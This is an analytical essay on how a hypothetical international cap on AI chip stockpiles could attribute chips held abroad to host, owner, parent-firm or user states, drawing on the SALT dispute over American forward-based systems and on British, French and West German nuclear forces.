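# Which country should AI chips held abroad count toward?

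## What it means to count a chip toward a country

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for training and running large artificial intelligence models. No treaty caps them today. If states ever agreed to restrain AI by limiting its hardware, they could use a stockpile cap, an agreed limit on the AI chips or total computing power that a country may hold. A stockpile cap needs an attribution rule, which assigns each chip to one country's total. Every plausible rule gives the same result for chips that a country's own companies buy, house and use at home. The rules give different results for a chip that is located in one country and owned by a company in a second, if that company's parent is in a third and its customer is in a fourth. Soviet and American negotiators had a similar dispute in the strategic arms talks over American weapons based in Europe.

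### Measuring a stock of chips

The number of chips is the crudest measure, and it misleads because chips differ so much in speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Under a cap on the number of chips, a country could more than double its computing power by replacing each H100 with a TPUv7, without changing its declared total.

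US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip performs per second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives 15,824, usually rounded to 16,000.

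The units are similar, but negotiators would need to check before substituting one for another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed or TPP score, while Epoch AI starts from 8-bit speed, so a chip that is unusually fast at 8-bit arithmetic counts for more under Epoch AI's conversion. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they count the capacity of any cluster that could be set up for AI work. They treat memory as secondary to speed, though it also matters for training.

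The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a global stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, an estimate based on financial reports and analysts' figures.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* defines a country's computing power as its stock of AI processors, weighted by the effectiveness of each, and puts the American lead over China at roughly 10 to 1. That definition is reasonable, but national totals are harder to settle because they depend on which processors count as a country's. One option is to count by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, with Google alone owning about a quarter. Counting by location would give a different result,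 since American companies also run a great deal of capacity abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, a review of 775 data center projects outside the United States, found that US companies operate 48% of them when weighted by investment value, which it uses as a rough proxy for capacity.

Even a public tally of AI chips needs a rule for attributing them. Epoch AI's ownership figures list individual American companies but give China a single entry, based on Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers and without explicitly modeling smuggled chips. This is a sensible rule for a statistician. But a treaty that only forbade each country to "hold" more than some number of H100-equivalents would not include such a rule, and the parties could read "hold" in at least four ways.

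### Four links between a chip and a state

The host state is the country where the chip is located. The owner is the legal entity that holds title to the chip, and the owner's state is the country where that entity is incorporated. Large companies hold assets through subsidiaries, so the owner is often a local company with few staff and no plans of its own. The controlling firm is the ultimate parent company that directs the owner, and its home state is the country where it has its headquarters. The user is the customer whose work runs on the chip, often by remote access from another country.

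Writers on "compute sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the computing power it depends on, use slightly different categories. Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, in a paper listed in Chinese as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), distinguish between the computing power on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips. A government can partly judge its dependence on foreign supply by the sellers' nationality. That would be a poor basis for a cap, though, because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips, so almost every country's stock would count toward the American total.

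Under ordinary business arrangements, the four links can lead to different countries. In colocation, one company supplies the building, power and cooling, and another brings the chips. The landlord may come from yet another country, but it doesn't own the chips or run anything on them, so its nationality doesn't affect which country they count toward. In a lease, a finance company buys the chips and keeps the title, while the operator runs them and pays for them over several years. The legal owner may be an entity set up for that one transaction, in whichever place suits the lenders.

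Cloud rental separates a chip's user from its owner most fully. The provider keeps both the chips and the title and sells time on them to customers who log in over a network. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with wide margins of error. Both companies own very little of that hardware and rent the rest from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A company can also be both a provider and a customer. Google, the largest owner, rents capacity from SpaceX.

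Most of these tenants and landlords are American, so counting chips by user instead of owner would change national totals little. The choice matters when the owner and user are from different countries, as they often are. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* described research that gave its highest grade for compute sovereignty to countries where domestic cloud companies operate data centers on home soil. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries received it.

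The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of advanced chips, faced the same problem when it designed a licensing scheme for data centers. Its guidance for applicants, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), recognizes that different parties may own the data center, guard it, own the computing equipment, secure it against intrusion and have access to the computing power.

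### One campus, four answers

A hypothetical campus in state H houses 100,000 H100s, or about 1.58 billion TPP. A subsidiary incorporated in state O holds title to the chips, and its parent is headquartered in state P. A firm from state U rents 80,000 of the chips, and the parent uses the other 20,000 for its own models.

| Attribution rule | State H | State O | State P | State U |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
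| Host state | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner's state | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Controlling firm's home state | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| User's state | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

Every row adds up to 100,000 because the attribution rule changes only which country the chips count toward. The choice of rule can therefore change which country is in breach without anyone buying, moving or switching off a chip. Suppose each of the four states also has 50,000 chips at home that count toward it under every rule, and the cap is 120,000. If the chips held abroad count toward the host, H has 150,000 and is over the cap. If they count toward the owner, O is over, and if they count toward the controlling firm's country, P is. If they count toward the user, U is over with 130,000, while P is under with 70,000.

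Leaving the rule unwritten would be worse than choosing a bad one. H could say that the chips belong to O's company, while O, P and U could say that they are in H. All four governments would then declare nothing for the campus, each on a defensible reading of the text, and no country's count would include its 100,000 chips.

The user row also depends on the assumption that the parent firm uses the chips that U's company does not rent. If those chips were idle, they would have no user, and a rule that counts chips by user would need a fallback for them. The rule would also need a date or an averaging period, since customers can change while the chips' owner stays the same.

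### What is in force

US export control is the closest existing practice to counting chips toward countries. The United States alone decides what may leave its territory or reach foreign buyers under its rules, and no other state has agreed to a limit on its own stock of chips. An exporter applies to BIS for a license for a particular sale. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, an application for advanced AI chips must include the total TPP and a purchase order, and BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on that order.

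In deciding these applications, BIS has looked at two of the four links together, the host state and the controlling firm's home state. Under its October 2023 rule (BIS, 2023), it presumed denial for shipments to Macau or to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. For other destinations that needed a license, it presumed approval unless the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The US has since made exceptions. Fudan University relays a 2026 Reuters report that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each.

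This kind of licensing doesn't require national totals. BIS came closer to a stockpile cap in January 2025 with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, often called the diffusion rule, which gave countries allocations of TPP. BIS therefore had to decide which chips counted toward each country's allocation. Chips that a company imported under an ordinary license counted toward the host country's allocation. If the company won approval as a "national validated end user", a status for operators that met security conditions, it received its own allocation in that country, and its later chips no longer counted toward the country's total. Chips exported to "universal" validated end users, a status open only to companies headquartered in a short list of countries, did not count toward country allocations either.

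Ownership also mattered, because BIS wanted the owner of the computing equipment to submit the application. Two identical chips in the same building could therefore have fallen under different ceilings, depending on who had bought each one and whether BIS had approved that buyer.

This is a weak precedent for a treaty. BIS was rationing American exports, so it did not have to decide how much the United States itself could hold or persuade a rival that the count was fair. The Trump administration also rescinded the scheme in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) records no successor framework.

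Published proposals for international agreements avoid the question of which country a chip counts toward. The halt agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would gather clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities and ban large training runs, and *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the same plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement that would keep advanced chips from states without certified AI regulation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, surveys five families of possible agreement, and none of the six examples in its summary is a cap on national chip stocks.

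Plans like these can leave open which country a chip counts toward, because two states can have the same duty over it. Belfield proposes that governments oversee AI trained within their territory or by companies headquartered there. Scher and colleagues make each party responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction", and international law allows a state to claim jurisdiction both over its territory and over its own companies abroad. If two governments report the same cluster to an inspectorate, the inspectors can remove the duplicate, but if both have to count it under a ceiling on their chips, one of them loses chips it was entitled to.

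NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a category error to apply arms control's counting and capping to AI, which it describes as a general-purpose capability that rests on an industrial base. This is an objection to caps under any attribution rule, but it also helps explain why attribution is awkward. Unlike intercontinental missiles, chips are commercial equipment with many uses, so companies lease, sublet and rent them out.

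No published treaty proposal appears to contain a rule for deciding which country a chip counts toward. The arguments for each possible rule have to come from treaty drafts, export rules and writing on compute sovereignty, which were mostly written to answer other questions.

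## American weapons in Europe and the SALT dispute

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were negotiations in which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to cap their long-range nuclear forces. SALT I ran from November 1969 to May 1972, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, and produced a treaty on missile defenses and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers. SALT II began in November 1972. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on its main limits at Vladivostok in November 1974, and Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979. According to the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Both governments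 said they would observe the limits anyway, but Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

The United States and the Soviet Union began with different lists of the weapons a cap should cover. Nazarkin (2021), in an account from the Russian side, writes that they had no mutual understanding of the agenda or of the scope of an agreement. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes wide differences over which weapons were "strategic". Both sides accepted that the word covered central systems, meaning intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. They disagreed about whether it also covered forward-based systems, the American nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles stationed in or near Europe and Asia, within reach of Soviet territory.

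### The reach test and the category test

The Soviet delegation proposed counting a weapon as strategic if it could reach the other side's territory. According to Russian Life (2007), this definition would have covered American bombers on aircraft carriers and at European bases, even though most of them had only short or medium range. The definition did not depend on who owned the airfield. A bomb dropped on Kiev would do the same damage whether the aircraft came from West Germany or Nebraska.

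Soviet leaders also pointed out that the United States had allies and bases around the edges of the Soviet Union, while the Soviet Union had nothing comparable around the United States. At Vladivostok the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, listed what Soviet citizens would ask about if their leaders accepted equal numbers, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 23 November 1974. His list included the American bases in Europe, the nuclear-armed fleet in the Mediterranean, the American submarines in Western European ports, and British and French weapons. Brezhnev added the bases in Japan. On this view, two countries with the same number of intercontinental missiles would not be equally secure if one of them could also strike the other from close range.

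The American delegation said the talks covered only intercontinental systems. It argued that the aircraft in Europe were there to counter Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers aimed at American allies. The Soviet definition would have counted the aircraft but not the missiles they were meant to offset, since a missile that could hit Paris but not New York was not strategic under the reach test. Washington also worried that if it traded aircraft that defended West Germany for fewer missiles aimed at Chicago, the West Germans would have reason to doubt the American commitment to defend them.

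Under the Soviet test, a weapon counts if its range is at least the distance from its base to the nearest point of the other side's territory, so the same aircraft can count at one base and not at another. The American test does not depend on the base. In its treaty form, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a land-based missile is intercontinental if its range is more than 5,500 kilometers, the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union. A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometers based 500 kilometers from the Soviet border therefore counts under the Soviet test but is not intercontinental under the treaty.

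| Weapon | Soviet reach test | American category test |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile in either country | Counts | Counts |
| American nuclear-capable aircraft in West Germany | Counts | Does not count |
| Soviet medium-range missile aimed at Western Europe | Does not count | Does not count |

The American test left out some weapons on both sides, while the Soviet test left out only Soviet ones. This was a good argument for the American test, but it didn't fully answer the Soviet complaint. Of the two states in the talks, only the Soviet Union faced the other's medium-range weapons. To treat the two exclusions as equivalent, it had to accept that a threat to an American ally was as relevant as a threat to one of the parties.

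### Setting the aircraft aside, 1970 to 1972

In July 1970 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, how the United States would handle "compensation", meaning the relationship between Soviet intermediate-range missiles and American forward-based aircraft. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of that meeting, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, shows that Kissinger suggested counting neither. Dobrynin indicated that this would not be an insurmountable problem.

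The Soviet delegation nevertheless increased its demands. At a White House meeting in December 1970, whose minutes are in the CIA's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970), Kissinger described how the Soviets had first urged the Americans to take the forward-based systems into account, then requested compensation for them, and now wanted both compensation and limits on the systems themselves. Kissinger thought the underlying concern was "not a frivolous one" and asked his colleagues to suppose that the United States deployed 200 F-111 bombers to Europe, which a cap on central systems alone would have allowed.

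The panel considered three responses. The United States could hold its position, or it could assure the Soviets in general terms that it would not use uncounted weapons to evade the agreement. The American delegation in Helsinki had recommended going further and promising not to increase the number of forward-based weapons except in response to Soviet increases. Nobody at the meeting supported this proposal. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that if Washington began to waffle, it would have an argument with the Russians every time it sent a carrier into the Mediterranean or rotated its aircraft. He also pointed out that the Soviets had never agreed to discuss their own medium bombers or submarine-launched cruise missiles. Richard Helms, the CIA director, said that if the Americans agreed to discuss forward bases, they should also bring up throw-weight,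 the payload a missile can carry, in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

The minutes also show how hard it was to say which aircraft were nuclear weapons, because many could carry either conventional or nuclear bombs. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, said that of several hundred such aircraft perhaps 100 were dedicated to nuclear use. Moorer replied that crews could switch the others between roles in about an hour. If the United States declared only the dedicated aircraft, the Soviets would have no assurance about the rest. Declaring all of them would make much of the conventional air force in Europe count as strategic.

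The two sides got past the dispute by narrowing the agreement. The Soviets had wanted to limit missile defenses first and leave offensive weapons for later, while the Americans had insisted on dealing with both. On 20 May 1971 the two governments compromised. In *The Soviet Line on SALT*, a memo to Kissinger from a member of his staff, Sonnenfeldt (1971) reported that Soviet delegates described the result as a separate treaty on missile defenses, with offensive limits negotiated at the same time but outside it. Sonnenfeldt does not mention the aircraft. But once the offensive part had shrunk to a temporary freeze on missile launchers, the negotiators could leave out all aircraft and postpone the argument over forward bases.

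The freeze produced unequal totals because the Soviet Union had more launchers in service and under construction. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* gives these figures:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
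| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

Each side could go above its starting number of submarine missiles only by dismantling the same number of older launchers, so adding the submarine ceilings to the land-based figures would overstate the totals. The United States would have had to retire 54 land-based missiles to reach its submarine ceiling of 710. The usable totals are therefore 1,054 land-based + 656 submarine = 1,710 for the United States and 1,618 + 740 = 2,358 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet lead of about 38%. Ford gives almost the same numbers, 1,710 and 2,360, in the memoir excerpted in the Ford Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*, and adds that the accord did not limit heavy bombers.

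The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) list the criticisms that American officials expected to have to answer. One was that the agreement ratified Soviet superiority, because the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs, missiles whose multiple warheads can strike separate targets, while the United States could not catch up in the number of launchers.

The Soviet and American accounts differ on whether the extra Soviet launchers were compensation for American forward bases. Gromyko came close to saying that they were when he told Ford in 1974 that if the totals became equal, Soviet citizens would ask about the bases. This implies that the unequal totals had made up for them. The official American summary says only that the agreement froze launchers at existing levels, so the gap reflected what each country had already built. The briefing notes also expected critics to say that forward-based systems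 and allied forces were all Washington had left to bargain with. That criticism fits the American account better, since it would make little sense if the extra launchers had already compensated for those forces.

The text supports neither side. None of its articles mentions forward-based systems, and Article VII says that the agreement does not prejudice the scope or terms of later limits. The Soviet Union could therefore raise the issue again, and did so in SALT II.

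### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

By 1974 Ford needed equal numbers, and he told Brezhnev that Congress and the American public would accept nothing else, even though the strategic case for equality was weak. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, said at the same meeting that on strategic grounds he would have preferred lower American totals in exchange for a lead in MIRVs, because the last 200 American launchers "would not be very good systems."

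Brezhnev opened by complaining that the American position had stiffened since his earlier talks with Kissinger in Moscow. He said the Soviets had raised forward-based systems in those talks and the two sides had finally agreed to leave the issue aside. But he and Gromyko both brought it up again when the Americans pressed for equal totals. Ford answered that he had understood any agreement would exclude forward-based systems. He then reluctantly offered to give up the American submarine base at Rota, in Spain.

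This was an odd concession, because the missiles on those submarines counted toward the American total wherever the boats docked. Leaving Rota would put the submarines further from their patrol areas without changing the count. The concession suggests that the Soviets cared about where weapons were as well as how many there were. Ford addressed a little of their concern about location outside the treaty, in a letter he would hand over at the signing, and did not change the counting rule.

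After a break, Brezhnev gave up his demand for a 200-launcher lead and proposed limits of 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side. Each side could divide its 2,400 among intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers as it chose. American aircraft in Europe would not count. The Reagan Library's history of the summits says the Soviets made a significant concession by dropping their demand on forward-based systems.

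Washington made its main concession on heavy missiles, the very large Soviet missiles that could carry more warheads than anything the Americans had. The Americans had wanted to limit each country to 180 heavy missiles with MIRVs. Ford offered to drop this limit if the Soviets agreed not to limit the missiles that bombers carried. Brezhnev objected that a bomber with ten missiles could not count as one launcher. The next day, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 24 November, Ford offered to count each long-range ballistic missile on a bomber as a launcher. The Soviets also asked for a ban on bomber-carried missiles with ranges over 3,000 kilometers. Ford said he could accept the ban if they put MIRVs on no more than 200 heavy missiles.

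The Soviets refused. Dobrynin told his colleagues that the Soviet Union would not want more than 200 anyway, but Brezhnev and Gromyko insisted on keeping the right to have more. In the end both demands were dropped, so there would be no ban on the longest-range missiles for bombers and no limit on heavy missiles or the MIRVs they carried. A bomber whose missiles had ranges of up to 600 kilometers would count as one launcher, and each missile with a longer range would count separately. A ban on new silos still restricted the number of heavy missiles indirectly, and the 1979 treaty prohibited any increase in their fixed launchers.

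In the American account of the two days, Ford traded the heavy-missile limit against the rules for bombers, and he answered the complaint about bases directly with an offer on Rota. The Americans therefore did not simply give way on heavy missiles in exchange for excluding their forward bases. But these terms were all part of one package, and the Soviets accepted equal totals without the bases only because the package also left their heavy missiles unrestricted.

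Once forward-based systems were excluded, the negotiators spent much of the next few years arguing over other borderline weapons, mainly American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber that the Americans called Backfire. If Backfire was a heavy bomber, it counted toward the ceiling of 2,400. This time Washington was worried about the reach of an aircraft that Moscow said was not strategic. The 1979 treaty kept 2,400 as its initial ceiling, to fall to 2,250 at the end of 1981, and banned circumvention of its terms. A protocol lasting until the end of 1981 prohibited the deployment of cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometers on land and at sea, which would have covered such missiles in Europe.

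### From aircraft to chips

In SALT, the United States and the Soviet Union disputed whether American weapons in Europe counted at all, but they agreed that the weapons were American. An American aircraft in West Germany belonged to the United States, and American crews flew it on American orders from an airfield that West Germany supplied. In the terms used for chips, the owner, the controlling party and the user were all American, and only the host state was different. When the Soviets asked for limits on these aircraft, they wanted them in the American total, and in these exchanges neither side proposed counting them toward the host.

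SALT practice is a useful precedent for some chips. Under it, an AI cluster that the US government ran at a military base in Japan would probably count as American, regardless of its location. Commercial data centers are harder to assign because their owners, parent firms and users can come from different countries. SALT had no rule for choosing between an owner and a user because the negotiators never needed one. The weapons also belonged to governments, which could state authoritatively what they had, whereas a government may not know what chips its companies' subsidiaries hold overseas.

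The American category test is easier to apply to AI chips. A treaty could define the chips it covers by a TPP threshold, just as SALT II defined intercontinental missiles by range, and a chip above the threshold would be covered in any country. But the parties would still need a rule for deciding which country each chip counts toward.

SALT also offers a way to count equipment that can do several jobs. Kissinger told Brezhnev that the United States would count a MIRVed missile as one MIRVed missile whether it carried three warheads or 23. SALT II extended this approach by counting every missile of a type as MIRVed once either side had tested that type with MIRVs. The negotiators relied only on features that the other side could observe. Chips pose a similar problem, because a customer can switch a cluster from running a chatbot to training a new model more easily than a crew could rearm an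 aircraft. A treaty could count each chip at its full rated performance, regardless of what it was doing on the day of an inspection.

The reach test doesn't work for chips. It worked for aircraft because a fighter-bomber that could strike Kiev from West Germany could not do so from Nebraska, so moving it home reduced the threat. But a customer who rents chips over a network can use them from almost anywhere. Moving a cluster from Virginia to Malaysia might add some delay, but an American company could keep training its models on it, and a Chinese company with an account could do the same in either place. If every chip counted toward each country from which someone could log in, most of the world's chips would count toward most countries. A sensible version of the test would have to depend on who has access, which leads to a rule based on the user or on the company that decides who the users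 are.

Moscow objected that a cap on weapons at home means little if the same government can put as many as it likes just over the border. This form of the argument still has some force, because a cap on chips in the United States would be open to the same objection if American companies could add unlimited capacity abroad for American customers.

Leaving the disputed items out of both totals, as Kissinger proposed in 1970, would therefore be riskier for chips than it was for aircraft. Both superpowers had medium-range weapons to leave out, and the cap still covered their much larger central forces. With chips, the excluded category would be large from the start because American companies already run so much capacity abroad. It could also grow quickly, since companies are already building data centers abroad for ordinary commercial reasons, whereas Washington would have needed the aircraft,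 the crews and its allies' consent to put 200 more F-111s in Europe.

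## British and French forces outside the count

The American aircraft in the SALT dispute were based on allied airfields but belonged to the United States. Britain and France had their own nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union also wanted the talks to take into account. The American total would then have included weapons that other governments owned and controlled. A cap on chips would raise a similar question about computing power owned by companies in allied countries.

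### Moscow's case for one Western total

Soviet diplomats first raised the British and French arsenals during SALT I, according to *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025), a history of the dispute from the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank. They saw little distinction between the United States and its allies because they believed Washington dominated NATO and had operational command of most British and French nuclear forces. The complaint also had a basis apart from that belief, since an equal Soviet-American ceiling would let the Soviet Union match only the American arsenal while it also faced the British and French ones.

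Britain's arrangements gave this argument some support. Under the Nassau agreement of 1962, the United States supplied Britain with Polaris submarine missiles. In a nuclear crisis the missiles would come under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, but Britain kept control of the firing chain. No submarine commander could fire without the prime minister's specific authority.

Henry Kissinger accepted part of the Soviet case. In a memorandum to President Ford that Zubenko quotes, he called the British and French submarine missiles "clearly no threat to us but a threat to them." He also reported that Brezhnev was mainly worried about the British missiles and seemed willing to overlook the French ones. Zubenko suggests this may have been because the British missiles had a longer range, about 4,600 kilometers against 3,000 for the first French type, or because Britain had closer ties to the United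 States. It is much easier to write a counting rule based on what a weapon can do than one based on who might influence its use.

### Why London, Paris and Washington refused

Britain refused for reasons of control and size. Its planners wanted to be able to destroy Moscow, the command system around it and five to ten other Soviet cities, a standard they called the Moscow criterion. Britain had only 64 missiles on four submarines, so it had little to give up, while a superpower could give up a few dozen launchers and still meet that standard many times over. Britain also relied on American technology, and Soviet negotiators were pressing the United States to limit nuclear cooperation with Britain and France. Neither SALT agreement contained such a limit, but Zubenko reports that the United States became more cautious about technical help during the talks.

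France's objection was more political. Charles de Gaulle had wanted a deterrent against an "abusive protector" as well as an aggressor, and a treaty that counted French missiles as American would have contradicted that purpose. In 1983, during the talks on intermediate-range weapons, President François Mitterrand also objected that Moscow wanted two foreign countries to bargain over French submarine missiles in talks that excluded their own. This was a fair criticism of those talks, but France and Britain also refused to join the strategic talks, which did cover American and Soviet submarines.

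The United States insisted on equality with the Soviet Union, the other party to the negotiations. Francis Pym, the British foreign secretary, also told the House of Commons that the understanding was parity between the two countries, according to Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament. If allied missiles had counted toward the American limit, the United States would have had to give up some of its own weapons to make room for ones it could not fire.

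Neither account fully describes the British forces. Britain had its own targeting plan and shared another with NATO, so its submarines were independent of the United States but still connected to it. A rule that either adds such a force to the American total or ignores it will be partly wrong. In 1972 the Soviet Union proposed an intermediate rule.

### The statement of May 1972

On 17 May 1972, nine days before the signing of the Interim Agreement, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, made a unilateral statement, which is in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the agreement. The Soviet Union, he said, agreed that while the agreement was in effect the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern ballistic missile submarines with up to 800 launchers. These figures included 41 American submarines with 656 launchers. Subtraction gives the allied share:

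| | Submarines | Launchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 41 | 656 |
| NATO allies | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 50 | 800 |

Semenov then said that if the allies increased their submarines beyond the number in service or under construction on the day of signing, the Soviet Union would have the right to a corresponding increase in its own. He added that the agreement's submarine terms only partially compensated for the strategic imbalance, and that later talks should settle the whole question, above all by removing American missile submarine bases abroad.

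The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied on 24 May that the United States did "not accept the validity of the considerations in that statement." Semenov repeated his statement on 26 May, the day of the signing, and Smith rejected it again.

The exchange did not change the agreement's text. The published record lists Semenov's statement separately from the interpretations that both delegations had initialed, so only the Soviet side claimed a right to match allied growth. If the allies had gone above nine submarines and Moscow had launched a sixty-third, one more than its limit, Washington would presumably have called it a violation. By Zubenko's count, Britain and France had four submarines each in 1975, so the claim had not been tested by then.

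Semenov had said that the larger Soviet submarine total was compensation two years before Gromyko implied the same about the larger Soviet totals. The United States rejected that reading along with the rest of Semenov's statement.

The statement had two weaknesses as a counting rule. First, the American ceilings of 44 submarines and 710 launchers, plus the allied share, came to 53 submarines and 854 launchers. This exceeded Semenov's figures, but only allied growth gave the Soviet Union the right to build more. Second, the statement counted submarines regardless of what they carried. In 1975, Britain's 64 missiles carried three warheads each, or 192 in total, while France's 64 early missiles carried one each, so an ally could have tripled its warheads without adding a submarine.

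### The offer of 162 missiles

The issue came back when the superpowers began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometers. NATO planned to deploy 572 American missiles in response unless the two sides reached an agreement. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its intermediate-range missiles.

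On 21 December 1982 Yuri Andropov, the new Soviet leader, offered to cut Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe to the number that Britain and France had if the United States canceled its deployment, according to *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov*. Time's *Communists* describes this as a cut from an estimated 250 missiles to 162.

The choice of unit mattered here too. The two sides would have had equal numbers of missiles, but the 162 SS-20s carried 486 warheads. A Soviet statement circulated by the United Nations put the number of warheads on British and French missiles at more than 400, which was close enough for Moscow to call the forces comparable in both missiles and warheads.

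Washington objected that the offer would have left the United States with nothing, because British and French forces would have used up the whole Western allowance. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, made this complaint about all the Soviet proposals, according to Time's *Diplomacy*. Hansard records that Lord Belstead called the offer "bogus" in the House of Lords because it equated land-based intermediate missiles with the strategic weapons of Britain and France.

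In its statement, the Soviet Union answered the British and French by asking why the West recognized their right to a deterrent but denied the Soviet Union a force of the same size for the same purpose. This was a good reply to anyone who defended the two arsenals as purely defensive. It was a weaker reply to West Germany, which had no authority over either arsenal and relied on the United States for protection. NATO governments feared that if the United States left the SS-20s unanswered, the Soviet Union would conclude that the Americans would not risk their own cities for Europe.

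The Reagan administration rejected the offer outright. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, proposed separate talks with Britain and France that October, but the Soviet side returned to its old demand within the month. In January 1986 he asked only that Britain and France promise not to expand their forces, and gave up the demand that Moscow keep missiles to compensate for them. After his summit with Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he largely let the issue go. In 1987 he told his defense minister that there would be no war with Britain or France. The treaty signed that December eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate missiles and left out the British and French forces.

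Zubenko concludes that Moscow mainly used the British and French arsenals as a bargaining chip, since it stopped pressing for them to be counted once it had settled the main terms at Vladivostok and again at Reykjavik. The timing supports this, but Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation in the later strategic arms talks (START I), told Zubenko that Soviet planners always took the two arsenals into account when they decided what ceilings to accept with the United States. A country can drop its demand for a formal counting rule and still get some of the rule's benefit by holding out for a higher ceiling.

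### West Germany's Pershing Ia missiles

West Germany's Pershing Ia missiles were harder to assign to a country in the 1987 negotiations than the British and French submarines, because their nuclear warheads belonged to the United States. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover the missiles. The United States and its allies answered that they were a third country's systems. Britain feared that if a treaty between the superpowers could cover one European ally's weapons, Moscow might use that precedent to press for including the British submarines.

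Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute in August 1987 by promising that West Germany would scrap its missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. The promise was separate from the treaty, so the United States never conceded that an ally's weapons counted as American, and the Soviet Union could still expect the missiles to be scrapped.

An allied government could make a similar promise to limit the stock of chips in its own territory by national law, as long as the United States and its rival kept to their caps. No one would then have to decide whether the chips were American. The precedent is weaker for allies that want more chips. Kohl gave up missiles that were useless as nuclear weapons without American warheads. Britain and France, which controlled their own weapons, made no such promise, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty anyway.

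### Positions since New START expired

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and did not cover Britain or France. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he wanted to know how any return to talks would account for their arsenals, according to TASS's *Russia is adamant British, French nuclear arsenals must be counted*. In September 2025 his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should begin between Moscow and Washington but would ultimately have to include the two arsenals, as Free Malaysia Today's *Kremlin says UK, French arsenals must join nuclear disarmament talks* (2025) reported. By 3 February 2026, two days before the treaty expired, he was saying that further discussions would be impossible unless they took those arsenals into account.

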